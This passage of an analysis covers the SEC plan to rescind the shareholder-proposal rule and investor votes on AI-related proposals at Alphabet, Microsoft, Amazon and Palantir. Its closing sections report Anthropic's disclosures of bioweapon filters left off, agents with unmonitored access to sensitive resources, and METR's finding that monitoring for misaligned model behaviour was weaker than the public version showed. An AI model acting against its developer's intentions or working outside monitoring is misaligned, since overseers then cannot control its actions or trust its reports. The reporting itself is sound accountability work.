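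Malinconico, writing for the Chamber before the proposal came out, called the present system a "tyranny of the minority", a phrase borrowed from Commissioner Uyeda, and said that retirement savers pay for it. "Tyranny" seems the wrong word, since the majority can vote a request down and the board can ignore one that passes. The more reasonable complaint is that a few shareholders can spend everybody's money and time on a cause that most shareholders don't support.

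The plan has opponents on the right as well as the left. Ceres, a nonprofit that campaigns with investors on sustainability, quotes Peter Flaherty of the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group that reached the settlement with Microsoft over proposal rights. Flaherty wrote that closing the process "doesn't remove politics from markets" and stops owners from settling their disagreements there.

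### What $39.6 million buys

The SEC estimates that rescission would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of talking points for investors who want Congress to oppose the plan. These figures imply about 800 proposals a year.

A large AI developer would save very little. Microsoft had six shareholder proposals on its 2025 ballot, which would come to $294,000 at $49,000 each. Its annual sales are about $280 billion, or roughly $294,000 every half minute. The expense would matter more to a small company that receives one proposal, but small companies don't build frontier models.

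McRitchie's main objection is that the SEC put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. He cites Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that passing a governance proposal was associated with a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond what the market would explain. At a company worth $10 billion, that is $130 million, more than three times the yearly saving the SEC estimates for the whole country. He also cites an SEC staff study of proxy access, the right of large, long-term shareholders to put their own nominees for director on the company's proxy card. The study found a return of 0.53% when a campaign for proxy access was announced. The right spread from six companies to about 800.

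These numbers are a good reason to doubt an analysis that counts only costs, but they provide little evidence about AI proposals. The research concerns changes to how companies are governed, many of which won majorities, and no request for a misuse report has come near a majority. An investor who thinks such a report would reveal a serious risk early has a plausible case, but nobody has measured what the report would be worth.

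According to Ceres, investors filed 264 proposals on disclosing sustainability risks between 2002 and 2024, and by 2025, 94% of S&P 500 companies published sustainability reports. Over roughly the same period, the share of those companies that elect every director annually rose from about 40% to 88%. The shift to annual elections is easier to credit to proposals, since shareholders often passed resolutions asking for it. Sustainability reports had other causes, including European regulation and pressure from large funds, so companies would have published some of them without the proposals.

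The estimate may also leave out the cost of disputes that shareholders would pursue in other ways. Ceres expects more lawsuits, more campaigns against directors and more proxy fights, in which a shareholder sends out a rival proxy card. If forty such disputes a year cost companies $1 million each, they would cancel out the estimated saving.

### Voting the silent shares

The change to Rule 14a-4 sounds technical, but it could determine whether the alternatives to Rule 14a-8 work.

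A shareholder whose proposal is not in the company's proxy statement can still present it at the meeting, as a "floor proposal," if state law and the company's bylaws allow. Few shareholders vote at the meeting because most have already sent in the company's proxy card, so the result depends on what managers may do with those proxies. Atkins explains that managers may currently vote them as they like on a proposal that arrived on time, unless the proponent has solicited the holders of a required percentage of shares, generally enough to pass the proposal. If the proponent has, the company's proxies are not counted in the vote on it.

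Suppose a pension fund wants an AI developer to report on misuse and sends shareholders its own proxy card. Shareholders with 80 million votes return the company's card, and others with 20 million return the fund's, casting 18 million votes for the report and 2 million against. If the fund has solicited enough shareholders, managers can't vote the 80 million on the request. If the company counts only votes for and against, the request passes with 90%.

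That result is absurd in one way, since holders of four-fifths of the votes took no part. It explains the SEC's complaint that companies feel compelled to put such proposals on their own proxy cards even though no federal rule requires it. Doing so at least lets all shareholders vote on them.

Under the amendment, managers could vote the 80 million shares unless the owners had ticked the box. If the owners of 8 million shares ticked it, managers would vote the other 72 million against the proposal, and support would fall from 90% to about 20% without anyone changing their mind about AI misuse.

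Atkins says the box gives shareholders "more agency", because today they can't withhold this authority. That is true, and large funds with voting policies would probably learn to use it, but most individuals would not. As McRitchie puts it, silence would count as consent. Ticking the box also wouldn't count as a vote for the report. To support it, a shareholder would still have to find and return the fund's card.

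The SEC's release considers two alternatives that would partly answer this objection. One would reverse the default, so that managers could vote only the shares of people who said yes. The other would give each proposal a separate box. With a single box, a shareholder who trusts managers to vote down a proposal about Bitcoin but doesn't want them voting on one about AI misuse has to allow both or neither. Reversing the default would be the more important change, but companies would then have the same problem they have now, because most of the proxies they hold would not address the proposal.

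The proposed amendment to Rule 14a-4 matters more if Rule 14a-8 is rescinded. Institutions own most of the stock of a company like Amazon, so a union or a state pension fund could solicit a majority of the votes by contacting a manageable number of institutions. If Rule 14a-8 disappeared and Rule 14a-4 stayed as it is, companies might prefer to print a modest request rather than risk losing a vote in which their own proxies didn't count. Atkins says shareholders might be more likely to file their own proxy materials after a rescission, and that the Commission proposed the amendment with this possibility in mind.

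### The Amazon resolution

United for Respect, a group that campaigns for retail and warehouse workers, published a floor proposal on AI for Amazon's 2026 meeting. It asks the company to set up an independent council to provide "formal oversight, review, and recommendations" on AI, robotics and automated decisions, including decisions about hiring, discipline and dismissal. Hourly warehouse staff and other frontline workers would make up most of the council, alongside worker advocates and outside experts. The supporting statement argues that opaque systems for managing workers expose Amazon to lawsuits and fines, and could increase staff turnover.

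The resolution reportedly received 0.001% of the vote. Amazon has more than 10 billion shares, so that is about 100,000 shares at most, fewer than many individual pension funds own.

The floor resolution probably did so badly because Amazon's proxy card gave shareholders no place to vote for it, so the result doesn't reflect their opinion of the proposal. Some large investors regularly back proposals about workers, and they would not all have rejected this one. When the Baptists' request about Amazon's customers was on the card in 2024, it won 16.8% of the vote. Even the request about AI censorship at Microsoft, which almost nobody supported, won nearly 700 times the floor resolution's share.

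It is unknown how many votes the council would have won on the company's proxy card, and it might have done badly. Funds that would welcome a report on automated dismissals could still object to giving a body of employees formal oversight of Amazon's technology, which is a much bigger demand than a request for information. We can't tell from the 0.001% how much was due to such objections and how much to the lack of access to the card. But the figure suggests that a proponent who loses the company's card, and can't afford to canvass with another, loses nearly all the votes. It is also useless for putting pressure on a board, because directors can't tell whether a quarter of their investors agreed with the proposal or none did.

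A proponent with money could do much better than that by sending out a proxy card and calling the big funds. So shareholders would probably still vote on AI misuse after rescission, but mostly on proposals from unions, public pension funds and wealthy investors. The religious orders that have done the most on this subject would need one of those as a partner.

### State law and company bylaws

Atkins says that rescission "would not eliminate the concept of shareholder proposals". States could write their own rules, companies could adopt bylaws where state law allowed it, and state courts would settle disputes. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Time to Rethink and Revitalize Shareholder Proposals* welcomes this. It suggests that companies, institutions and states could try different ownership thresholds, limits on the number of proposals and filters against abuse, perhaps with standards set by the stock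 exchanges. Delaware's courts would draw the line between the board's power and the shareholders'.

Some experiments with proposal rules might be good. For example, a developer could promise to print any proposal backed by holders of 1% of its stock, even if it concerns ordinary business. That would suit a coalition with a serious question about misuse better than the present rule. Microsoft's promise to preserve proposal rights through 2027 shows that a company can commit to such rights voluntarily. But McRitchie points out that boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders, so a board that grants this right might withdraw it after an embarrassing proposal.

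Current state law is not encouraging for proponents. Delaware's statute does not address advisory proposals, and lawyers disagree about whether shareholders have any right to make them. Texas already lets some companies require proponents to hold $1 million of stock. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" as legislatures in Delaware, Texas and elsewhere face the question for the first time in 80 years.

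Atkins sees the same competition as a source of innovation. The disagreement is about whom the states are competing to attract. Boards usually choose where to incorporate and have to propose any move, so a state that wants companies has a reason to please directors. Optimists reply that investors will pay less for shares with weak rights, which gives directors a reason to choose a state that protects shareholders. This pressure looks weak in AI at present, since investors bought into Anthropic's record listing despite its warning about how little their votes would count.

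### Where the plan stands

The SEC sent its draft to other parts of the government for review on 28 August, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC moves to eliminate shareholder proposal rule, shift power to states*, and the public comment period closed on 20 November. Rule 14a-8 remains law until a rescission takes effect, and the Commission had not held a final vote by the start of December. McRitchie thinks one could come before the 2027 proxy season.

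Rescission could disrupt proposals being filed now. Many companies with spring meetings set their proposal deadlines in November or December. If the Commission rescinded the rule in March, a developer might omit a proposal on misuse that it had received on time and had no ground to exclude under the rule. McRitchie wants proposals already submitted to stay under the current rule, and wants no change until states have workable alternatives. The first request would be easy for the Commission to grant, but the second could postpone rescission indefinitely, since no state has to act.

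Opponents would almost certainly sue over a final rule, and *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that experts think litigation could pause it. Besides the argument about section 14(a), challengers could point to the benefits missing from the SEC's analysis, because courts expect an agency to consider important evidence on both sides before it abandons a rule that people have relied on for decades.

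Congress could overturn a final rule with a resolution under the Congressional Review Act, an option McRitchie lists. The president would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override a veto. President Trump is unlikely to sign, because he ordered the review that led to this proposal. Congress could also write a minimum right to make proposals into the Exchange Act, which even some supporters of rescission have urged. That bill would face the same veto, but it would remove the Commission's main legal objection by providing the authority that Atkins says is missing.

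## How shareholders have voted on AI proposals

Shareholders have voted on dozens of AI proposals submitted under Rule 14a-8, and none has won a majority. Two of the highest levels of support came early, in 2024, when the AFL-CIO's request for an AI transparency report won about 37.5% of the vote at Apple and about 43% at Netflix.

Support at the largest developers has fallen since then. Glass Lewis calculates that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won 21.4% support on average in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. These averages exclude Apple and Netflix, so the loss of the two popular proposals there did not cause the fall.

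*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 AI proposals in the US market in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. Support in 2026 ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%. Human rights proposals had about the same median.

### Results by type of request

Shareholders treat some kinds of AI request much more favourably than others:

| Subject of the request | Votes in favour |
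| --- | --- |
| How the company uses AI | Netflix about 43%, Apple about 37.5% (2024) |
| Government, surveillance or military use | Microsoft 27.5% and 26.3% (2025), Amazon 16.8% (2024), Palantir 12.5% (2026), Alphabet 6.0% (2026) |
| Meeting climate goals as AI uses more energy | Amazon 18.4%, Alphabet 7.4%, Meta 6.9% (2026) |
| Data used to train AI | Microsoft 13.4% (2025), Alphabet 12.3%, Meta 10.2% (2026) |
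| AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet 9.3% (2026) |
| Board oversight of AI | Alphabet 3.7% (2026) |
| Political or religious bias in AI | Microsoft 0.7% (2025) |

The figures for Alphabet, Meta and Palantir look low partly because insiders at those companies hold shares with extra votes.

The training data requests at Alphabet and Meta came from the National Legal and Policy Center, and they did unusually well for proposals from a conservative group. According to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), proposals on social issues from opponents of environmental and social investing averaged 2% support at technology companies in 2026. The group had asked about the risks of "unethical or improper usage of external data", which can worry a privacy campaigner as much as a conservative. Westcott's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports that the proxy adviser Institutional Shareholder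 Services (ISS) recommended voting for both requests. Almost nobody voted for the bias request at Microsoft except people who already believed that AI was censoring them.

Vancity Investment Management asked Alphabet for an outside assessment of what more it could do to limit false information, and left the methods to the board. The supporting text, in PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*, cites a test in which Google's Gemini spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. ISS recommended voting against the proposal.

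The board oversight request, from a Canadian church pension plan, asked Alphabet only to write AI into the charter of the board's audit committee, which would have cost almost nothing. Alphabet replied that it had set up a separate Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Glass Lewis thinks investors hesitate to overrule a board "unless the proponent has identified a clear problem", and that some may worry about overloading audit committees. Shareholders do like governance proposals that give them more power. At the same meeting, a request for equal voting rights won 31% of the vote.

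### Alphabet's Proposal 11

On 5 June 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on Proposal 11, a request about governments' use of Google's cloud and AI. The investment firm Zevin Asset Management had filed it for two clients.

Zevin asked Alphabet's board for a public report, at reasonable cost and without proprietary information, on the operational, reputational, regulatory and legal risks the company faces from gaps in its oversight of customer and user data. According to the text in PRI's database, the report should evaluate how such gaps could lead Google's products or cloud to facilitate "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting in contexts of governmental overreach". It should also recommend ways to reduce the risks.

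The main example in the supporting statement was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Zevin argued that Google had accepted terms limiting its power to restrict what the customer did, which seemed to conflict with its acceptable use policy. Zevin added that Alphabet's risk disclosures did not discuss what customers might do with Google Cloud. But much of the statement was about Google's own handling of personal data, including a French fine of €50 million and a jury award of $425 million to users who had switched off tracking.

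Alphabet's board recommended voting against the proposal. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the board's reply that Alphabet already had a "robust, multi-layered framework for data privacy and security" and that its disclosures "already provide meaningful transparency". This answers the complaints about personal data better than the complaint about Nimbus. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin told Nolan that investors wanted to know whether Google could see how a government used its tools, and whether it would intervene if it found misuse. A company can protect its users' data well and still be unable to answer either question. Zevin's request itself never mentioned misuse by customers, which made it easier for the board to oppose.

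More than 40 investors backed the proposal. They managed $1.15 trillion between them but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet stock, or 0.05% of the company. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, then announced it would vote for it too. Pinilla said this showed the concern went beyond "Zevin and a handful of investors picking on Alphabet".

The Norwegian fund's support is also some evidence that the request was reasonable in form. Under its voting guidelines, the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, considers supporting well-founded requests for disclosure but rejects proposals that impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods.

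The Anti-Defamation League and JLens campaigned against the proposal, arguing that its focus on Nimbus singled out Israel. ISS also opposed it. The proposal received 6.03% support, with about 744 million votes in favour and 11.6 billion against.

### Taking out the founders' votes

That percentage says little about what most Alphabet investors thought, because the founders hold 52.9% of the votes. Alphabet does not publish results by class of share, but it is possible to estimate how everyone else voted:

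1. Shareholders with 91.3% of all votes took part in the meeting, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).
2. If the founders used all their votes, they cast 52.9 ÷ 91.3, or about 57.9%, of the total.
3. Everyone else therefore cast about 42.1%.
4. If the founders voted against Proposal 11, all of its support came from that 42.1%. Support among the other shareholders was then 6.03 ÷ 42.1, or about 14.3%.

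The founders very probably voted against the proposal, since both sit on the board that opposed it. If they abstained or voted in favour, support among the other shareholders was lower than calculated here.

However, the turnout figure includes 580 million "broker non-votes", shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions. Brokers may vote such shares only on routine matters like the choice of auditor, so these shares did not count on Proposal 11. Without broker non-votes and abstentions, the founders cast about 61% of the votes, and support among everyone else rises to about 15.4%.

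*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* uses a different method that excludes all Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and reports 18.5% support. This treats every Class B share as a vote against the proposal, but directors and officers, including the founders, hold only 92% of them. If some of the other holders voted in favour or didn't vote, 18.5% is too high. A fair summary is that Proposal 11 won around 15% of the votes that the founders did not control.

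The same Class B method gives 37.6% for the training data request, 28.6% for misinformation and 11.5% for board oversight (Proposal 11). The adjustment multiplies every result at the meeting by roughly the same factor, so Proposal 11 remains well behind the other two. Founder control lowers the reported support for these proposals without changing how other investors rank them.

### Microsoft and its military customers

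No founder controls the vote at Microsoft, so its results need no such adjustment. The request for a misuse report won 26.34% of the vote in December 2025. An individual shareholder's request about data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records won slightly more, 27.48%, according to Microsoft. That request included the risk that governments would use Microsoft's technology for surveillance or repression.

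The misuse request received about twice as much support as the training data request on the same ballot. At Alphabet, by contrast, the training data request received twice as much support as the surveillance request.

ISS's recommendations may be part of the reason. ISS backed the misuse request at Microsoft, support that GeekWire describes as rare for a first filing, although Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. At Alphabet, ISS backed the training data request and opposed Proposal 11.

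The evidence was also much stronger at Microsoft. In September 2025 the company cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud services after finding evidence that supported The Guardian's report of mass surveillance. The Microsoft filers could therefore point to a failure that the company had partly confirmed, while Zevin had only a contract and a concern about its terms. We can't tell from the vote totals whether investors followed ISS or the evidence, which may also have persuaded ISS.

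Earlier proposals about the military won less support, or there is less information about their results. Microsoft's shareholders rejected one on military technology in 2022. GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals on anti-climate investing, military tech* reports that that year's most popular shareholder proposal, on tax, won about 23%, so the military proposal won less than that. In December 2024, shareholders rejected another proposal on military applications, along with one on human rights and three on the risks of AI, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI’s risks*.

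The second vote on the misuse request is due on 8 December 2026.

### Palantir and the retailers

Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and government agencies, held a similar vote in June 2026. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace had asked for an assessment of the "actual and potential human rights impacts" of Palantir's products. The request won 12.47% of all votes, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*.

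Its supporters say it did far better among ordinary investors. A statement published by the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace (2026) puts support among shareholders who are not insiders at 56%. If all the insiders voted against the proposal, they must have cast almost 78% of the votes for both percentages to be right. If they cast 70% instead, support among the others would be about 42%. The claimed majority therefore depends heavily on who counts as an insider and how the insiders voted.

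Proposals about surveillance can receive little support even at companies where no founder controls the vote. At Home Depot and Lowe's, shareholders asked about customer privacy and licence plate cameras whose data might reach immigration authorities. Westcott reports that these proposals received 8.9% and 9.1% of the vote.

### Why support fell

Average support for AI proposals fell from 9.8% in 2025 to 7.6% in 2026, mostly because different proposals reached a vote. The 2026 average covers ten votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, including one on the Amazon floor resolution, which most shareholders had no practical way to support. Excluding that vote raises the average to 8.4%, and also excluding a request about Alphabet's water use, which won 1.5%, raises it to 9.3%.

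Comparing requests made in both years is a fairer test than dropping weak proposals only from 2026, since there may have been some in 2025 too. Support for the training data proposal barely moved at Meta or Alphabet. Requests about AI's energy use and climate goals averaged 10.5% across the three companies in 2025 and 10.9% in 2026, according to Westcott, although support at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. At Digital Realty, which owns data centres, support for a report on water risks more than doubled, from 10.4% to 22.5%. Investors do not seem to have turned against AI proposals between 2025 and 2026.

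The earlier and larger fall, from 21.4% to 9.8%, is harder to explain. A change in the mix of proposals probably contributed here too, as environmental questions about AI became more common after 2024, but the averages alone don't show how much difference that made.

Large investors often say they reject prescriptive proposals, meaning those that tell managers what to do. The board oversight vote at Alphabet fits this pattern, but other votes there don't. In 2025 shareholders asked the company for a human rights assessment of its AI-driven advertising, done by an outsider and published by 1 June 2026. The proposal won 14.29% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices*. Proposal 11 set no deadline and let the board choose who wrote the report, yet it won less than half as much support. Prescriptive wording may defeat a particular proposal,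 but it doesn't look like the main reason support has declined.

In February 2025, SEC staff issued guidance that made it riskier for large funds to press companies for changes. A fund that did so might lose the right to report its stake as a passive investor and have to make fuller disclosures. Zepralka and colleagues write that many funds changed how they dealt with companies as a result, and that the guidance may also have affected their votes. The timing is consistent with this, since the 2025 meetings followed within months. Investors were also reluctant to punish boards in 2026. Amazon's directors easily won re-election despite the campaign against them over excluded proposals.

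The share of environmental and social proposals that ISS backed fell at the same time, from 43% in 2024 to 10% in 2025, then rose to 13% in 2026, by Westcott's count. Cooley reports that social proposals averaged 34% support in 2026 when ISS backed them and 10% when it opposed them, but warns that this is a correlation. ISS presumably backs better proposals, and funds might have voted for many of those anyway.

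Political pressure may be why funds and ISS became more cautious, in which case it is not a separate explanation for the fall from 21.4% to 9.8%. President Trump's order telling the SEC to examine proxy advisers cannot have caused the fall, because it came in December 2025, after that year's spring meetings. But federal and state officials had begun putting other pressure on investors earlier. Some states have also tried to make advisers publish a financial analysis whenever they oppose a board, though courts have blocked several of these laws.

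**Better company disclosure.** Boards nearly always say that they already publish enough, and sometimes this is a reasonable argument. Alphabet's new risk committee may well have reduced support for the board oversight request. But in 2025 Google replaced its pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance with a more general promise to develop AI responsibly. Investors who voted on Proposal 11 therefore had less reassurance on that subject than before, yet few outside the founders' block supported it. If better disclosure were persuading investors, support for repeated requests should have fallen between 2025 and 2026, but it mostly held steady.

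Westcott reports that support for environmental and social proposals in general fell for four years before levelling off at about 10% in 2026. This broader decline makes a cause specific to AI less likely, and makes the large funds, ISS and the political climate more likely causes. Vote totals can't separate the effects of these three, because they changed together. Funds' own voting records could help, since they would let a researcher see which funds switched sides on a request that shareholders voted on in both 2024 and 2025.

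The misuse request that Microsoft shareholders will vote on in December 2026 is nearly the same as the old one, so if support drops well below 26%, more prescriptive wording won't be the reason. But in June 2026, Microsoft published a summary of its investigation into the Israeli military's use of its cloud. The filers call the summary inadequate, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. A lower vote could therefore mean that funds had become more cautious, or that they found the summary good enough.

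## What companies disclosed after proposals were filed

Shareholders have voted down every AI proposal so far, but a company may still disclose information because of a proposal that failed or never reached a vote. This is hard to prove, because a board that issues an AI report a few months after a vote may have already planned it, or may be responding to regulators, employees or the press. The AFL-CIO's campaign for AI transparency reports is a useful place to start because the union federation sent nearly the same request to several companies and got different responses.

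### One request, several outcomes

The AFL-CIO announced the campaign in October 2023, during the Hollywood actors' strike. Besides Apple and Disney, its targets included Comcast, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, according to TVNewsCheck. The Comcast proposal, which appears in PRI's *AI Transparency Report at Comcast Corp*, asked for the same report as the Disney proposal, covering AI use, board oversight and ethical guidelines.

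*Shareholders Prod Big Tech, Entertainment Giants Over AI Risks* (Hudson, 2024) reports that by mid-April 2024 the AFL-CIO had withdrawn the proposal at Disney and Comcast, saying that both companies had agreed to disclose more. Disney had earlier failed to exclude the proposal. Apple's shareholders had voted on it in February. AFL-CIO (2024) listed votes at Warner for 3 June and at Netflix for 6 June. The proposal received 24% support at Warner, according to PRI's *AI Transparency Report at Warner Brothers Discovery*.

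Disney and Comcast are the clearest cases of an AI proposal producing a promise. Each company promised "more information on the use of AI" in return for the union withdrawing its proposal. The promise was vague. A new report or two extra paragraphs in an existing one could satisfy it, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether either company had kept it.

A year earlier, Warner had made a much more precise deal on political spending. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, withdrew a proposal after the company wrote to the state's pension fund listing what it would publish. According to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Bros. to Reveal Political Spending After NY Fund Proposal* (2023), the list included state and local contributions, payments to certain political organisations, and the names of trade associations. Anyone with the letter could later check the company's website for each item.

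The effect of the votes is harder to determine. In June 2024, less than four months after the union's proposal won 37.5% of the vote at Apple, the company announced its generative AI features and published four principles for responsible AI development. The union had asked for ethical guidelines, among other things. But Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had already told shareholders at the February meeting to expect AI news later that year, and a company launching an AI product would probably publish some principles anyway. The principles also concerned Apple's products, whereas the union had asked about AI in the company's operations, such as software that might sort job applicants.

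Netflix published guidance on generative AI for its production partners in August 2025, 14 months after its shareholders voted on the proposal. By then it was using the technology in its own shows, which gave it enough reason to write the guidance even without the proposal.

### The misinformation proposals

Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on AI-generated misinformation. Microsoft's shareholders voted on its proposal in December 2023, with about 21% in favour, and Microsoft published its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* five months later. The vote can't have caused the report, because Microsoft had already promised a yearly one in July 2023, when the White House was collecting voluntary commitments from leading AI developers.

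Meta announced in February 2024 that it would label AI-generated images made with other companies' tools. It widened the policy in April, after its Oversight Board criticised the old rules. Google, Meta and Microsoft also signed an accord that February against deceptive AI in the year's elections. All of this came before shareholders at Meta and Alphabet voted on Arjuna's proposals in May and June. The pending votes may have added some pressure, though probably much less than the elections in dozens of countries did.

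There is a stronger case that the misuse request at Microsoft influenced disclosure. The company published its summary of the investigation into the Israeli military's use of its cloud in June 2026, between the two votes, and a board facing a second vote has good reason to want something to show investors. But The Guardian's reporting started the investigation, and it is unclear how much the filers contributed.

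### What happened with climate risk

A single case can't separate a proposal's effect from other events at the time. Studies of many companies can do this better, and the closest parallel is research on climate risk. *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks* (Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan, 2021) followed 265 large US companies between 2010 and 2016. Each year a nonprofit called CDP asked companies to describe three kinds of climate risk: regulation, physical damage, and others such as changing consumer tastes. The researchers gave a company one point for each kind it disclosed, then tested whether its score rose in the year after shareholders filed environmental proposals, allowing for trends that affected all the companies.

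The average disclosure score was 2.2 out of 3, and each proposal was associated with an increase of about 0.1, or 4.6%. That is roughly one more kind of risk disclosed by one company for every ten proposals. The effect is small, but most of these proposals had been voted down.

A company that is becoming more open might attract proposals and also disclose more, without the proposals causing the disclosure. The researchers therefore looked at "waves", in which one shareholder sent the same proposal to at least five companies in a season. A shareholder who targets many companies is less likely to have chosen any one of them for its particular circumstances. Using this method, they estimated a rise of 0.35, or about 16%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6.

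The AFL-CIO's campaign would count as a wave, and it also shows the method's weakness. The union targeted entertainment companies because writers and actors had just been on strike, partly over AI, so those companies had reasons to publish AI policies even without a proposal. Climate campaigners may have chosen targets in a similar way, and their proposals often came with letters, meetings and bad press, so the 16% may partly measure the effect of the whole campaign.

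Proposals from institutions such as pension funds and responsible-investment firms had a clear effect, which came mainly from institutions that hold shares for a long time. The estimated effect of proposals from individuals, unions and religious groups was about half as large and might be zero. But the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and the results hardly changed when the researchers counted unions and religious groups as institutions. The data therefore don't establish that filers like the AFL-CIO and the Catholic sisters who lead the Microsoft filing have less influence than pension funds.

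It is unclear how much of this applies to AI, but low support alone may not prevent a proposal from leading to disclosure. Flammer and colleagues cite earlier research in which social and environmental proposals won an average of 13.5% of the vote, not far above what AI proposals win now.

Climate disclosure also had other advantages over AI disclosure. CDP gave every company the same questions, whereas the nearest equivalent for AI, a voluntary reporting framework that the OECD launched in 2025, mostly invites developers to describe their practices. A list of tests that a model failed might help an attacker, while revealing that a factory may flood creates no similar risk. The researchers scored companies on whether they addressed a subject, not on how candidly they did so. Their study is a reason to expect that a proposal can prompt a developer to say something about misuse, but it is little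 evidence of whether the disclosure would be informative.

### After a majority vote

In May 2017 ExxonMobil's shareholders passed a proposal requesting a report on climate risk, with 63% in favour according to a news report that Flammer and colleagues quote. Exxon had fought the proposal aggressively, but within months it agreed to produce the report. Exxon wrote the report itself, published it in February 2018, and concluded that its reserves faced little risk.

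Boards have good reason to respond when a proposal passes. In *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (2010), Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben studied 620 governance proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004. Boards adopted them more often after the Enron scandal, and outside directors who adopted them were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats. Boards that listen to shareholders may also be better in other ways, so adopting proposals may not explain the whole difference.

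Institutional Shareholder Services, a proxy adviser, may recommend voting against individual directors, a committee or the whole board if the board failed to act on a proposal that won a majority of votes cast the previous year. The adviser first considers what the board did, what reasons it gave and whether it talked to shareholders, so a board that carries out only part of a request would need to explain why.

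Glass Lewis, the other large adviser, has a similar policy for proposals that win a majority. Its 2025 guidelines also asked boards to respond when a proposal fails with more than about 30% support, by talking to investors and publishing how they addressed the concerns. This policy would have applied to Apple and Netflix if it had existed in 2024. Two human rights proposals at Microsoft in 2025 fell just short of the threshold, with 26% and 27% support.

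At companies with unequal voting rights, Glass Lewis looks at how unaffiliated shareholders voted. If the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace are right that 56% of outside investors backed their request at Palantir, Glass Lewis would expect the board to respond, even though the official result was 12.5%. But recommending votes against directors has little effect where insiders can re-elect them. Glass Lewis also plans to stop issuing a single set of house recommendations in 2027.

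### What a report would have to contain

The Exxon report and the loose promises at Disney and Comcast suggest that shareholders should decide in advance what they would accept as an answer. One test is whether an outsider could later show that a statement was false. Nobody can disprove that a company "takes misuse seriously", but it is possible to disprove that it closed 400 accounts for illegal surveillance. For an AI developer, meaningful disclosure would cover six subjects:

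| Subject | What a reader could check | Too vague to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | Which dangers the company tested for, on which models, and the results | "We test rigorously" |
| Prohibited uses | A list of banned uses and the date of each change | "We deploy AI responsibly" |
| Enforcement | Accounts closed or restricted in a year, by type of violation | "We act on violations" |
| Government customers | Which rules the company relaxes for them, and who approves it | "We comply with the law" |
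| Incidents | What went wrong, for how long, and who noticed | "We are always learning" |
| Outside review | Who did it, what they saw, and what the company removed | "We consult experts" |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers tests and incidents well. It describes evaluations of the software that monitors the company's own use of its models, and discusses ways its assessment could be wrong. It also discloses embarrassing failures that a company seeking only good publicity would have left out. For eleven months, Anthropic did not screen contractor traffic with the filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists further incidents, including AI agents that had access to sensitive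 resources without monitoring.

The report covers catastrophic risk, not everyday misuse. Anthropic has published counts of banned accounts since 2025, and in 2024 it described exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies, for purposes like foreign intelligence analysis. It was still private when it published this, so Rule 14a-8 did not apply to it. Shareholder proposals are evidently not the only way to get detailed disclosure, and perhaps not the main one.

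Some of the numbers in Microsoft's first transparency report, from 2024, measure effort rather than outcomes. For example, Microsoft counted about 300 requests for internal review of sensitive AI uses in 2023. An investor worried about military customers would want to know how many of those reviews ended in a refusal and how many involved governments.

Google's disclosure is weakest on government customers. It publishes a list of prohibited uses for its generative AI, but lets itself make exceptions where it thinks the public benefit outweighs the harm. In February 2025 it also dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance, which shows that disclosure can shrink even while shareholders keep filing proposals. Two of the investors behind Alphabet's Proposal 11 argue in ImpactAlpha's *Google's business is now dependent on AI* that this leaves them with "no objective metrics" for when the company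 would refuse a contract. In April 2026, hundreds of employees asked Google's chief executive not to offer its AI to the Pentagon for classified work, and Google made the deal anyway. Google's remaining principles mention human oversight and international law, but shareholders can't tell from them what the Pentagon may do with its AI.

### What a public version can leave out

Anthropic's August report also shows why outside review matters. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read a fuller private version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the chapter on whether models might act against their developer's intentions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for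 confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The chapter on automated research left out less, but the effect of the omission is easier to see. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, but the public wording would be equally accurate for a factor of 1.2.

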